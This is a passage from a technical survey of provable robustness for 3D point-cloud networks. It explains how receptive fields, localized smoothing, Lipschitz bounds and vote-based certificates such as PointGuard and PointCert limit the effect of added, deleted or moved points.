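PointNet's pooled feature connects every label to the whole cloud, but Qi and colleagues proved that it depends on few of the points. With $K$ pooled values, there is a critical set $\mathcal{C}_S$ of at most $K$ points in the cloud $S$, and a larger set $\mathcal{N}_S$ of harmless positions, such that

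$$\mathcal{C}_S\subseteq T\subseteq\mathcal{N}_S$$

guarantees the same pooled feature for the altered cloud $T$. If $K=1{,}024$ and a scan has 100,000 points, deleting any one of at least 98,976 points leaves the pooled feature unchanged. But the critical points can be anywhere, and one added point outside $\mathcal{N}_S$ can change the feature that every label uses. PointNet's T-Nets also use max pooling and have critical points of their own.

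The receptive field is smaller if the network pools over a fixed crop. For indoor scenes, Qi and colleagues divided rooms into blocks of 1 by 1 metre and segmented each block separately, but they also gave the network each point's position relative to the room, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a room 10 metres long, a point added 2.5 metres beyond the far wall would change that wall's coordinate from 1 to 0.8. Other coordinates along that axis would shrink in proportion, including those in blocks far from the added point.

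Rescaling the cloud has the same effect. For PointNet++, Qi and colleagues centred each object and scaled it to fit inside a ball of radius 1. A new point twice as far from the centre as the previous farthest point would shrink the object to about half its size. A sparse-convolution entry in *Large-Scale 3D Shape Reconstruction and Segmentation from ShapeNet Core55* (2017) scaled each cloud by its $\ell_2$ norm before dividing it into voxels.

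Software may also place the origin of the voxel grid at the smallest coordinates in the scan. Suppose an attacker adds a point 2 cm beyond the previous minimum along one axis. With 5 cm voxels, every cell boundary on that axis moves by 2 cm, and about 40% of the points end up on the other side of a boundary. The network therefore receives different voxels even in parts of the scan the attacker didn't change.

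### Sample centres and nearest neighbours

PointNet++ groups points around a set of centres, extracts a feature from each group, and repeats this with fewer centres and larger groups. It chooses the centres by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen.

Suppose points lie at every metre from 0 to 12 along a line, and the network selects four centres, starting at 0. If ties go to the lower position, the centres are 0, 12, 6 and 3. If an attacker adds a point at 20, the centres become 0, 20, 10 and 5, so three of the four change even though the original points stay in place. Deleting a centre can also change all the later selections.

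Qi and colleagues tested how sensitive PointNet++ is to the choice of starting point. Over ten random seeds, its accuracy on ModelNet40 had a standard deviation of only 0.17 percentage points. This suggests that ordinary variation has little effect, but it does not bound the effect of a deliberately placed point.

PointNet++ groups points around each centre with a ball query, which takes points within a fixed radius up to a maximum number. An added point can push another out of a full group only if both are inside the same ball, so the query is local even though the choice of centres is not. To return to full resolution, PointNet++ interpolates each point's features from the three nearest centres, however far away they are. The version for part segmentation also pools over the whole object.

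Farthest-point sampling is too slow for large scans. It takes about 200 seconds to sample from a million points, while random sampling takes 0.004 seconds (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *RandLA-Net*). RandLA-Net therefore samples at random and links each point to its 16 nearest neighbours. After two rounds of neighbour search, a point's features can depend on up to $16^2=256$ points.

An added point can enter a point's neighbourhood only if it is closer than the current 16th neighbour, so in a single search the original distance to that neighbour still limits how far away a neighbour can be. Deleting a neighbour, however, brings in a replacement that may be far away. Suppose a distant pedestrian consists of 16 isolated points, and each point counts as its own neighbour. If an attacker deletes one, each of the other 15 gains a neighbour from another object, perhaps a wall five metres behind.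 If the attacker can delete at most $d$ points, the distance to the original $(16+d)$-th neighbour is a safe limit.

These distances grow with distance from the sensor. According to *Lang3DSeg* (2026), LiDAR point density falls with the square of that distance. At 50 metres it is about 1/25 of the density at 10 metres, so the same number of neighbours covers a region about five times as wide.

Random sampling can also spread a local change. If a program shuffles all the points and keeps the first quarter, adding one point can change the entire shuffle, and therefore which points are kept throughout the scan. The program could avoid this by using a fixed function of each point's coordinates to decide whether to keep it, so that adding a point wouldn't change the decisions about the others.

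### Convolution within a fixed radius

*KPConv* (2019) introduced kernel point convolution, which applies weights located at a set of points around each centre and uses all input points within a fixed radius. Between levels, it divides space into a grid and replaces the points in each occupied cell with their average position. Adding or deleting a point can change the average position in its own cell, or make that cell occupied or empty, so the next layer's input positions can change only near that point.

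Returning to full resolution is also local. The network copies each point's features from the nearest averaged position. A labelled point always shares a cell with at least one averaged position, because the point itself keeps the cell occupied even if the attacker deletes every other point nearby. The nearest averaged position is therefore no farther away than the cell's diagonal.

For outdoor scans, *KPConv* used 6 cm cells at the first of five levels and doubled the cell size at each level after that. Rigid kernels have a radius of 2.5 cells, so their radii range from 15 cm to 2.4 metres. The version with movable kernel points has a radius of 5 cells at each level, and it too uses only points inside its fixed radius.

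With two rigid convolutions per level, the radii add up to 9.3 metres, not counting the steps that return to full resolution. Cropping gives a tighter limit because the network processes outdoor scenes in spheres with a radius of 3 metres. It averages the predictions from all spheres that contain a point, so inputs more than 6 metres away can't affect that point's label, provided the spheres' positions don't depend on the scan.

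*FKAConv* (2020) also samples with a grid, but selects one existing point from each occupied cell instead of averaging the cell's points. If the cell size and origin are fixed, adding or deleting a point can change only the selection in that point's cell. The paper includes a method for estimating the cell size, but a proof needs a size that the attacker cannot influence.

### New links between occupied voxels

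In ordinary sparse convolution, a cell becomes active if any cell under the kernel is active. One occupied voxel produces $3^3$ active cells after one size-3 convolution and $5^3$ after two. *Point Cloud Based Scene Segmentation* (2025) explains that submanifold convolution avoids this spread by computing an output only where the input cell was already active.

Gaps in the scan can block information. In a row of five voxels where only voxel 3 is empty, size-3 submanifold convolutions alone cannot carry information from voxel 5 to voxel 2, however many layers there are. If an attacker adds a point in voxel 3, the information can reach voxel 2 in three layers, through voxels 4 and 3. Graham and colleagues use strided convolutions partly to let separate groups of occupied voxels exchange information without such a link.

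A receptive field traced through only the original occupied voxels is therefore too small for a proof. But the link cannot carry information farther than a dense convolution would. Three size-3 layers reach at most three voxels in each direction, whichever voxels are occupied, and voxel 5 is exactly three away from voxel 2. The width formula counts every voxel, occupied or empty, so the field it gives remains valid under additions and deletions. The same reasoning gives the 204-voxel limit for the U-Net above.

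### Neighbours in a range image

Projection-based networks such as SalsaNext, CENet and FRNet convert a scan into a range image, in which each pixel corresponds to a direction from the sensor. In an image with 2,048 columns covering a full circle, neighbouring columns are 0.18° apart. Adjacent pixels can contain points at very different distances, such as a pedestrian 10 metres away and a building 60 metres away.

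In a range image, a convolution's receptive field is a wedge that extends from the sensor to any depth. Araujo and colleagues calculated that ResNet-50, an image classifier, has a receptive field 483 pixels wide. On a range image with 2,048 columns, a field of that width would cover 85°. If the image keeps only the nearest point in each pixel, adding a point can also remove a more distant one from the network's input.

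Other projections have a similar problem. *Feasibility of Indoor Frame-Wise Lidar Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes WaffleIron as a network that projects points onto two-dimensional grids and applies dense convolutions. Each grid cell combines all the points that line up along the projection direction. A grid viewed from above combines a road with a tree branch over it, and one viewed from the side could combine points from opposite sides of a street.

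A fusion network combines several representations, and its receptive field is as wide as the widest among them. HARP-NeXt (2025) includes a range-image branch, so its field also has no fixed limit in depth. A proof for *RaSFNet* (2026), another LiDAR fusion network, would likewise have to account for every branch.

### Groups along a sorted order

Transformers use attention, which computes each point's new features as a weighted combination of features from other points. Comparing every pair of points in a LiDAR scan would take too much computation, so Point Transformer V3 sorts the points along a curve through space and applies attention within groups of consecutive points. *Lang3DSeg* uses this design for outdoor LiDAR segmentation.

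Suppose eight points in sorted order form two groups, ABCD and EFGH. If an attacker adds a point X at the beginning, the groups become XABC, DEFG and H. Point D now receives information from E, F and G instead of A, B and C, even if X is far from all of them. In a scan of 120,000 points with groups of 1,000, one insertion at the beginning moves a point across each of the 119 boundaries. A deletion moves the boundaries in the opposite direction.

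Fixed boundaries in the list of points would not be enough to limit the receptive field either, because equal numbers of points can cover very different distances. Attention within fixed blocks of space would limit it if the rest of the network did too.

*VaViT* (2026) applies a plain vision transformer to driving scans. In a standard vision transformer, every part of the input can attend to every other, so the theoretical receptive field covers the whole input from the first attention layer. The attention weights between distant objects may be tiny, but the field must still include both objects unless there is a proven bound on the weights' effect.

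### Operations that keep the field bounded

The table shows whether each operation has a fixed spatial limit when an attacker can add or delete points:

| Operation | Bounded under additions? | Bounded under deletions? | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pooling or full attention | No | No | Every label can depend on the whole scan |
| Farthest-point sampling | No | No | Centres can change everywhere |
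| Random sampling from one shuffled list | No | No | The whole sample can change |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes, in a given scan | Only if the number of deletions is limited | Distance to the original neighbours |
| Ball query or kernel point convolution | Yes | Yes | Fixed radius |
| Sampling in fixed grid cells | Yes | Yes | Cell size |
| Sparse voxel convolution on a fixed grid | Yes | Yes | Width of the equivalent dense convolution |
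| Range-image convolution | In angle only | In angle only | No limit in depth |
| Attention in equal-sized groups along a sorted order | No | No | Group boundaries can shift throughout the scan |
| Grid origin or scale computed from the scan | No | No | Every point's cell or coordinates can change |
| Any network on fixed crops | Yes | Yes | Size of the crop, if all calculations stay inside it |

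A strictly local model can use a grid with a fixed origin and cell size, sample points within each cell, and restrict convolutions to a fixed radius or a fixed number of voxels. Any pooling or attention must stay inside fixed regions, and batch normalisation must use stored averages.

Published comparisons suggest that some of these choices can be made with little loss of accuracy. For object classification on ModelNet40, Qi and colleagues reached 90.7% with a ball query of radius 0.2, compared with 90.3% for 64 nearest neighbours. On indoor scans from the S3DIS dataset, *KPConv* reports an mIoU of 65.4% for its rigid version and 41.1% for PointNet. The two networks differ in many ways besides pooling, but a network can evidently do well without a pooled feature for the whole scene.

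Fixing the grid origin should also do little harm to accuracy. Graham and colleagues moved and rotated each object at random before segmentation, so their network had to work with many alignments between object and grid. They did not measure the effect of fixing the origin on its own.

For driving scenes, *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* retrained networks of several types with the same procedure. MinkowskiNet, a sparse voxel network, is the closest of these to the bounded design. Its mIoU on clean scans compares with the others as follows:

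| Network | Main representation | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | Sparse voxels | 64.3% | 73.5% |
| FRNet | Range image | 66.0% | 75.1% |
| HARP-NeXt | Range image and points | 65.1% | 77.1% |
| Point Transformer V3 | Sorted points | not reported | 78.4% |

MinkowskiNet scores 1.7 percentage points below the best network in the table on SemanticKITTI and 4.9 points below on nuScenes. These gaps only roughly indicate how much a bounded receptive field lowers the score, since the networks also differ in size and many other details. On people and cyclists in SemanticKITTI, grouped into one class, MinkowskiNet scored 83.5% and FRNet 55.6%.

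## What can be proved when every label may depend on the whole scan?

A network with attention or global pooling has no bounded receptive field, so the collective certificate for strictly local models is no better than the naive count. In practice, each label may still depend mostly on nearby input. Schuchardt and colleagues call such models softly local, and their localized smoothing method uses noise to bound the effect of distant changes. Massena and colleagues instead use Lipschitz networks, which limit the combined change in all output scores. Both methods were developed for inputs other than point clouds.

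### Weak noise nearby, strong noise far away

Ordinary randomized smoothing adds equally strong noise everywhere. Localized smoothing divides the input into regions and uses a different noise distribution for the labels in each one. When it predicts the labels in region A, it adds weak noise to A to preserve the detail they depend on, and stronger noise to regions farther away to make the predictions less sensitive to changes there.

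Let $\sigma_{n,d}$ be the standard deviation of the noise on input value $d$ when the model predicts label $n$, and let $q_n$ be the probability of that label under the noise. Dividing every input value by its own $\sigma_{n,d}$ turns the noise into standard Gaussian noise, so the usual radius formula applies to the rescaled distances. Label $n$ stays the same whenever

$$\sum_d w_{n,d}\,(x'_d-x_d)^2<\eta_n,\qquad w_{n,d}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{n,d}^2},\qquad \eta_n=\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_n)\big)^2 .$$

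The weight $w_{n,d}$ is large where the noise is weak, so a nearby change uses up much more of the limit $\eta_n$ than a distant change of the same size.

An attacker with a total $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ now has to divide it among the input values. Let $b_d$ be the squared change to value $d$, and let $t_n$ equal 1 if label $n$ counts as lost. The collective certificate is

$$\min_{b\ge0,\ t\in\{0,1\}}\ |T|-\sum_{n\in T}t_n\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_d w_{n,d}\,b_d\ge\eta_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_d b_d\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

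This program has the same form as the one for strict receptive fields, but with a continuous weight instead of a yes-or-no indicator. If the noise outside a label's region is infinitely strong, the distant weights become zero and the result is the strict certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues keep the program small by using one budget variable per region instead of one per pixel, and by letting $t_n$ be a fraction.

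For example, take two regions with one label each. The noise is 0.15 in a label's own region and 1.0 in the other, and each label has probability 0.99. Then $\eta=2.326^2=5.41$, the near weight is $1/0.15^2=44.4$, and the far weight is 1. To break one label, the attacker needs a squared change of $5.41/44.4=0.122$ in its region, which is a distance of 0.35. Breaking both requires

$$44.4\,b_1+b_2\ge5.41\qquad\text{and}\qquad b_1+44.4\,b_2\ge5.41 .$$

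Adding the two conditions gives $b_1+b_2\ge10.82/45.4=0.238$, a distance of 0.49. So for any budget between 0.35 and 0.49, at least one label stays the same, although the naive count is 0.

The noise in the other region doesn't have to be very strong. With noise of 0.3 there, breaking both labels already takes a distance of 0.44. With infinite noise it takes 0.494, barely more than with noise of 1.0.

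With more regions, however, the small far weights add up. If there are $k$ regions with the same two noise levels, breaking every label takes a distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\eta}{w_{\text{near}}+(k-1)\,w_{\text{far}}}} .$$

This extension of the example is a derivation, not a published result. It gives the following distances:

| Regions | Far noise 1.0 | Strictly local model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
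| 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1.94 | 3.49 |

For a strictly local model, the distance keeps growing with the square root of the number of regions. For a softly local model with far noise of 1.0, it cannot exceed 2.33, because a change of that size breaks every label wherever the attacker makes it. Soft locality is therefore almost as good as strict locality for a few objects, but considerably weaker for a hundred.

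### Results on photographs

Schuchardt and colleagues compared localized smoothing with SegCertify on 100 Pascal-VOC photographs at half resolution. They measured each certificate by its average certifiable radius, which is the area under its curve of certified accuracy against budget. For example, if 80% of pixels keep a correct label up to a budget of 0.5 and none do beyond it, the radius is 0.4.

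Localized smoothing raised the average certifiable radius by up to 22.4 percentage points at the same mIoU for the network that labels each quarter of a picture with the other three blanked out. A radius is a distance, so it is unclear whether this means an increase of 0.224 or a relative gain of 22.4%. Both methods used 153,600 noisy runs per picture.

The more relevant test used a 3 by 5 grid of regions and an ordinary U-Net, a convolutional network whose labels could depend on the whole picture. With 10,240 runs per label, localized smoothing gave the better trade-off between mIoU and radius among models with an mIoU above 35.3%. For example, SegCertify with noise of 0.1 reached an mIoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24, while localized smoothing with noise between 0.09 and 0.2 reached an mIoU 6.1 points higher and a radius of 0.25.

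Most of the benefit at large budgets came from the linear program. With noise levels between 0.15 and 1.0, naively counting the localized certificates gave no guarantees beyond a budget of 0.45. The linear program extended this limit to 1.15.

The number of runs largely explains the limit of 0.45. Each picture had 41,500 pixels, and the allowed chance of error was 0.01. For a label that never changes, the earlier calculation gives a provable probability of at most about 0.9985 with 10,240 runs. The largest radius at noise 0.15 is then $0.15\times2.97$, or about 0.45.

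The comparison gave localized smoothing an advantage because it used 153,600 runs of the network (10,240 for each of 15 regions). SegCertify uses the same runs for every label, so it needed only 10,240. With 153,600 runs, SegCertify's largest provable radius rose by about a quarter, from 2.97 to 3.72 times the noise level, and it did better across most of the range. Localized smoothing remained better only for models with an mIoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%.

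On 50 street images from Cityscapes, localized smoothing did worse. With 24 regions and 24 times as many runs, it beat SegCertify only for models with an mIoU of at most 21%. With the same total number of runs, that limit fell to 11%. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. They hadn't trained these networks on localized noise, distance on the grid may not match which pixels the network relies on, and DeepLabV3's widely spaced filters may make it less local than a U-Net.

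The method worked better on the Citeseer citation graph, even with equal totals. The network, APPNP, combines predictions from the whole graph but gives closely connected nodes more weight. For certificates against deleted attributes, some locally smoothed models were about 7 percentage points more accurate than the best uniformly smoothed model and had significantly larger certified radii. This fits the idea that the gain depends on how local the network is, although the graph task also used a different certificate and a different kind of noise.

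### Limiting the change in every score

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to bound a network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. A layer that computes weighted sums has a constant equal to the largest singular value of its weight matrix, ReLU has a constant of 1, and the product of the constants of successive layers is an upper bound on $L$. This bound is usually too large to be useful in ordinary networks, so Massena and colleagues train networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1.

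Without such a limit, a large gap between the two highest scores does not guarantee robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier had a gap of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to close it. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap on the same image guaranteed a radius of about 0.24. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the rule for converting a classifier's gap into a radius.

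For segmentation, Massena and colleagues use the count described earlier, in which changing pixel $n$ costs $R_n^2$ of the squared budget and the attacker starts with the cheapest pixels. For any set of pixels $S$, the largest number that can be wrong is

$$N_S(\varepsilon)=\max\Big\{m:\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}R_{(k)}^2\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

where $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest radius in $S$. Pixels that are already wrong have radius 0, so they come first and use up none of the budget. Certified accuracy is $1-N_S(\varepsilon)/|S|$. No other choice can change more labels, because replacing a cheap pixel with a more expensive one never saves budget.

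The same count limits the miss rate, the share of an object's pixels that the network fails to recognise. Here $S$ is the set of pixels that truly belong to the object, and the miss rate is at most $N_S(\varepsilon)/|S|$. Suppose a pedestrian covers 40 pixels, the network already misses four of them, and the other 36 each have a radius of 0.05. A perturbation within a budget of 0.1 can make the network miss at most $0.01/0.0025=4$ more, so the miss rate cannot exceed 20%.

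On medical images of polyps, the average bound on the miss rate was 61% at a budget of 0.1 and 87% at 0.3. Conversely, the sum of the smallest squared radii gives the square of the smallest budget that could produce a chosen miss rate. For a miss rate of 70%, that budget averaged 0.423 across the images. A few very robust images can raise this average even if many others fail at much smaller budgets.

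High certified accuracy over a whole street can hide weak guarantees for small objects, because an attacker can spend the entire budget on one class. Massena and colleagues also bounded the intersection over union of the "person" class on Cityscapes. Their method tries every split of the budget between hiding real people and making other pixels look like people:

| Budget | Guaranteed intersection over union for people |
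|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

At a budget of 0.1, the guarantee for people is almost worthless, although 81.8% of all pixels provably keep a correct label.

### Speed and accuracy against SegCertify

Massena and colleagues compared their Lipschitz network with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, counting abstentions as errors:

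| Radius | Method | Network runs | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify had only 60 runs. At radius 0.1 and noise 0.2, a pixel whose label never changes needs 57 runs to pass the strictest test, so almost any disagreement among the 60 leads to abstention. Increasing the number of runs from 60 to 80 raised certified accuracy by about 30 percentage points, with the noise level chosen separately for each number of runs.

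The times also depend heavily on the software. At radius 0.17, doubling the runs from 60 to 120 added only 3 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per run. At that rate, running the network accounts for about 4 of the 62 seconds in the 80-run test. Most of the rest probably went to the statistical tests for a million pixels, a step that Schuchardt and colleagues found too fast to measure in their own software. If SegCertify took only those 4 seconds, the Lipschitz network would be about 40 times faster instead of 600.

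Massena and colleagues left localized smoothing out of this comparison, citing a time of 1,204 seconds per image. That was the time for 153,600 runs on half-size Cityscapes images, and Schuchardt and colleagues gave SegCertify the same number of runs. Solving the linear program took only 2.78 seconds. At the same speed per run, 24 regions with 80 runs each would take about 15 seconds, although so few runs would weaken the certificate.

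When SegCertify and the Lipschitz bound were applied to the same network on small pictures of pets, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 runs to prove more than the Lipschitz bound did. SegCertify's better results on Cityscapes may therefore come partly from using a more accurate network. In a separate test on clean Cityscapes images, a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 trained for accuracy reached an mIoU of 51.8%, compared with 64.6% for the ordinary version. Its margins were still too small for useful certificates, so the certified network had to be even less accurate.

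The Lipschitz guarantee has no sampling error, but software can still compute it incorrectly. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that reported 98.4% of handwritten digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks existed within that radius. One common way of estimating a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large.

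### When noise moves points between regions

No published work appears to test localized smoothing on 3D data. The following analysis of how it would transfer is derived here, except for the theorem on changing noise levels.

Moving a point in a scan can take it into another region, whereas changing a pixel's colour leaves the pixel in its region. If the noise level depends on a point's current position, the attacker can therefore change the noise distribution as well as the input, but the certificate above assumes that the distribution keeps its shape.

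*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that a classifier can still be certified with such noise if the noise level is constant for all inputs within distance $R_\sigma$. The label then holds within the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and the usual certified radius $R_c$. In a large scan, $R_\sigma$ would be tiny, because an attacker can use the whole allowed perturbation on the point closest to a region border. With 120,000 points spread evenly over square regions 10 metres wide, that point would typically be about 0.02 mm from a border.

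The noise level must therefore depend on something the attacker can't change. It could depend on the direction of the laser beam if the threat model allows an attacker to alter only the measured distances. The regions would then be groups of beam directions, and each measurement would stay in its region however far its point moved. But a pedestrian and the building behind it could share a region, so angular distance would have to serve as a proxy for spatial distance.

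Even with fixed noise levels, strong noise could make the labels less accurate. Suppose a wall has 1,000 points one metre outside a pedestrian's region, and the distant noise has a standard deviation of one metre in each coordinate. In each run, about 160 of them would land on the pedestrian's side of the border, whereas strong noise on distant pixels in an image leaves nearby pixels unchanged. The guarantee would remain valid, but more labels would fluctuate between runs and their certified radii would shrink. The network could avoid this by ignoring measurements from other regions, but it would then be strictly local.

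### Jumps between voxels and neighbours

Lipschitz certificates face a different problem, because many point networks respond to tiny movements with sudden jumps. This analysis is also a derivation. If a point lies just short of the border between two voxels, moving it by a millionth of a metre can empty one voxel and fill the other, which changes their occupancy values from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of $\sqrt2$. Closer to the border, an even smaller movement causes the same jump. No finite $L$ can therefore bound the jump relative to the movement, even if the later layers have tightly limited sensitivity.

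One could instead count how many points can cross a border. Moving a point across its nearest border, at distance $d$, uses $d^2$ of the squared budget, so sorting the distances gives the largest possible number of crossings. Each crossing changes at most two occupancy values by 1, so $m$ crossings move the occupancy values by at most $\sqrt{2m}$. If the network that takes these values as input is Lipschitz, its Lipschitz constant then bounds the change in its output.

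This bound is valid but probably too weak to be useful. For example, if 120,000 points are spread evenly inside 5 cm voxels, an attacker with a total $\ell_2$ budget of 1 cm can push about 4,000 of them across a voxel border, moving each by at most 0.3 mm. The bound on the change in occupancy is then about 89, even though the $\ell_2$ norm of the points' displacement is only 0.01 m.

Choosing a fixed number of nearest neighbours causes similar jumps. If two candidates for the last place are 50.0 cm and 50.1 cm away, moving one by 2 mm can replace a point on a pedestrian with a point on a wall. A network could avoid this by giving each neighbour a weight that falls gradually to zero at a fixed radius $r$, such as $\max(0,\,1-\text{distance}/r)$, so that a point has no influence as it enters or leaves the neighbourhood. Dense neighbourhoods would still be sensitive, because many small changes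 can add up. For 100 neighbours and a radius of half a metre, the sum of these weights has a Lipschitz constant of up to $\sqrt{100}/0.5=20$ with respect to the neighbours' positions.

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, even though it does not select neighbours abruptly. It computes scores by multiplying input features with each other, so its sensitivity grows with the size of those features. Brau and colleagues describe a version based on squared distances whose bound is finite but gets worse as the number of inputs grows, which would be a disadvantage for large scans. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

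### Point networks that can have a Lipschitz bound

PointNet without its T-Nets avoids these jumps because it processes each point separately and then takes a maximum. The difficulty is that it then copies the pooled feature to every point. Massena and colleagues keep their network's Lipschitz constant at 1 by dividing joined outputs by the square root of the number of outputs. The same rule would divide the pooled feature by about 346 in a scan of 120,000 points, since each point gets a copy. The bound would hold, but each label would receive very little information about the rest of the scene.

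A bound for point sets also needs a suitable measure of distance. As Schuchardt and colleagues note in their work on equivariant tasks, ordinary $\ell_p$ distances don't suit such data, since merely reordering the points can look like a large change. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, study three distances that ignore order. For sets that may differ in size, they find that each common way of pooling has a finite constant for only one of them:

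| Pooling | Distance with a finite constant | What the distance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Earth mover's distance | How far points must move on average to turn one set into the other |
| Maximum | Hausdorff distance | The largest gap between a point in one set and the nearest point in the other |
| Sum | Matching distance | The total movement after pairing the points, plus the length of every unpaired vector |

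Some forms of attention pooling have no finite constant for any of the three, even when all sets have the same size.

These results are the closest published basis for a Lipschitz point network, but they concern networks that produce one output for the whole set. On ModelNet40 objects, the bounds were tight for mean pooling and very loose for maximum pooling. Nikolentzos and Skianis also took the point farthest from the origin in the whole collection and added it to each test object. Classification accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points with mean pooling and by 20.1 with maximum pooling. A single extreme point can determine the maximum but has little weight in a mean over many points.

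## What can be proved when the attacker adds or deletes points?

An $\ell_2$ distance compares each point's old position with its new one. An added point has no old position, so no $\ell_2$ radius covers even one added point. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) points out that Gaussian smoothing has the same limitation, because its proof requires the number of points to stay fixed.

In practice, a radius rarely covers even one point that can move anywhere, though in principle it can cover a few. ModelNet40 objects fit in a cube with a diagonal of 3.46, so a single point can move an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 3.46. With noise of 0.5, the level Liu and colleagues chose for comparison, and 10,000 runs, the largest provable radius is about 1.5.

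Certificates against added and deleted points hold up to a given number of changed points, rather than a given distance moved. The methods that produce them run a classifier on many small parts of the cloud and take a vote. An altered point can affect only the votes of the parts that contain it.

### Votes over random samples

PointGuard classifies whole objects. It draws $k$ of the cloud's $n$ points at random, classifies this small sample, and repeats the process thousands of times. The most frequent label wins. Let $\gamma$ be a lower bound on the winner's lead, meaning the difference between the probabilities of the two most frequent labels. The label then stays the same under each attack on $r$ points if the condition in the table holds. The last column gives the largest $r$ for $n=2{,}048$, $k=16$ and $\gamma=0.8$:

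| Attack | Condition | Largest $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Modify $r$ points | $2\big(1-\binom{n-r}{k}/\binom{n}{k}\big)<\gamma$ | 64 |
| Add $r$ points | $\binom{n+r}{k}/\binom{n}{k}-1<\gamma$ | 76 |
| Delete $r$ points | $1-\binom{n-r}{k}/\binom{n}{k}<\gamma$ | 195 |

The conditions come from counting samples. A fraction $\binom{n-r}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ of the samples contain none of the $r$ modified points. In the worst case, all the others switch from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by twice their share. Deleting points only removes samples, so the runner-up gains no new votes. Adding points keeps every old sample but creates new ones, which may all vote for the runner-up. Liu and colleagues prove that these limits are the best possible without more information about the classifier.

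On ModelNet40, with the same $n$ and $k$ as in the table, PointGuard certified the correct class for 69.7% of objects when the attacker could modify 30 points. An ordinary PointNet classified none of the objects correctly under an actual attack of that size. When the attacker could delete 50, 100 or 150 points, PointGuard certified 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5% of objects, respectively. DUP-Net, a defence without a certificate, scored only about 3 to 4 percentage points higher against one deletion attack, whereas PointGuard's figures hold for every deletion attack of the same size.

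Smaller samples are less likely to contain an altered point, but they lower accuracy because the classifier gets fewer points. Liu and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by training the classifier on samples instead of whole objects. A fixed sample size is also poorly suited to inputs that differ greatly in size. *AdaptDel* (2025), a method for sequences, deletes elements at a rate that can vary with the input. Its bounds depend on the longest subsequence that the original and altered inputs share. For an unordered cloud, the natural counterpart would be the set of shared points.

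### Votes over fixed groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random samples with fixed groups, which removes the sampling error. It writes each point's coordinates as text and applies a hash function, which always gives the same random-looking number for the same text. It uses that number to assign the point to one of $m$ groups. The classifier then labels each non-empty group, and the most common label is the prediction.

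Adding or deleting a point changes one group. Modifying a point can change two, the group it leaves and the group it joins. Let $M_l$ be the number of votes for label $l$, let $y$ be the winner, and let $\tau$ be 1 for additions or deletions and 2 for modifications. The label stays the same for up to

$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{M_y-\max_{l\neq y}\big(M_l+\mathbf{1}[y>l]\big)}{2\tau}\right\rfloor$$

altered points. The indicator accounts for ties, which go to the label with the lower number. Suppose 300 of 400 groups vote "chair", 60 vote "table", and ties go to "chair". The lead of 240 votes protects the label against 120 added points or 60 modified ones. The guarantee is deterministic, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it too is the best possible for an arbitrary classifier.

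Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on ModelNet40, dividing each object's 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25. PointCert certified the correct class for 79% of objects when an attacker could add, delete or modify 50 points in any combination. PointGuard certified none. To match the two methods' accuracy without an attack, they had given PointGuard samples of 256 points. About 73% of such samples contain at least one of 50 modified points, so the attacker controls a majority of them. In PointCert, the same attack affects at most 100 of the 400 groups.

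PointCert's advantage depends on how well the classifier handles very sparse groups. PointCert worked best when Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on such groups. If the classifier had been trained only on complete objects, adding a network that fills in missing points helped. Under actual attacks that deleted thousands of points, PointGuard was more accurate, because its samples still contained 256 points while PointCert's groups shrank with each deletion.

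Rescaling each group separately after hashing is safe, but rescaling the whole cloud before hashing would invalidate the proof, because one distant added point could then change every point's group.

Counting altered groups doesn't help when every point moves slightly, because every group then contains altered points. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* groups points by their role in the object's overall shape, and its theorem bounds how many groups gain or lose members. But small movements also change the coordinates in groups that keep the same members. The theorem does not guarantee that those groups' votes stay the same without a condition on how the classifier responds to such changes.

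### Dense clusters of added points

A physical object placed in front of a sensor produces many points close together, which can easily exceed a limit on their number. Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues, in *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, therefore sample regions of space instead of points. Their method divides space into voxels, picks $k$ of the $V$ occupied voxels at random, and classifies the points inside them. If an attack affects $a$ voxels, the share of samples it can reach is

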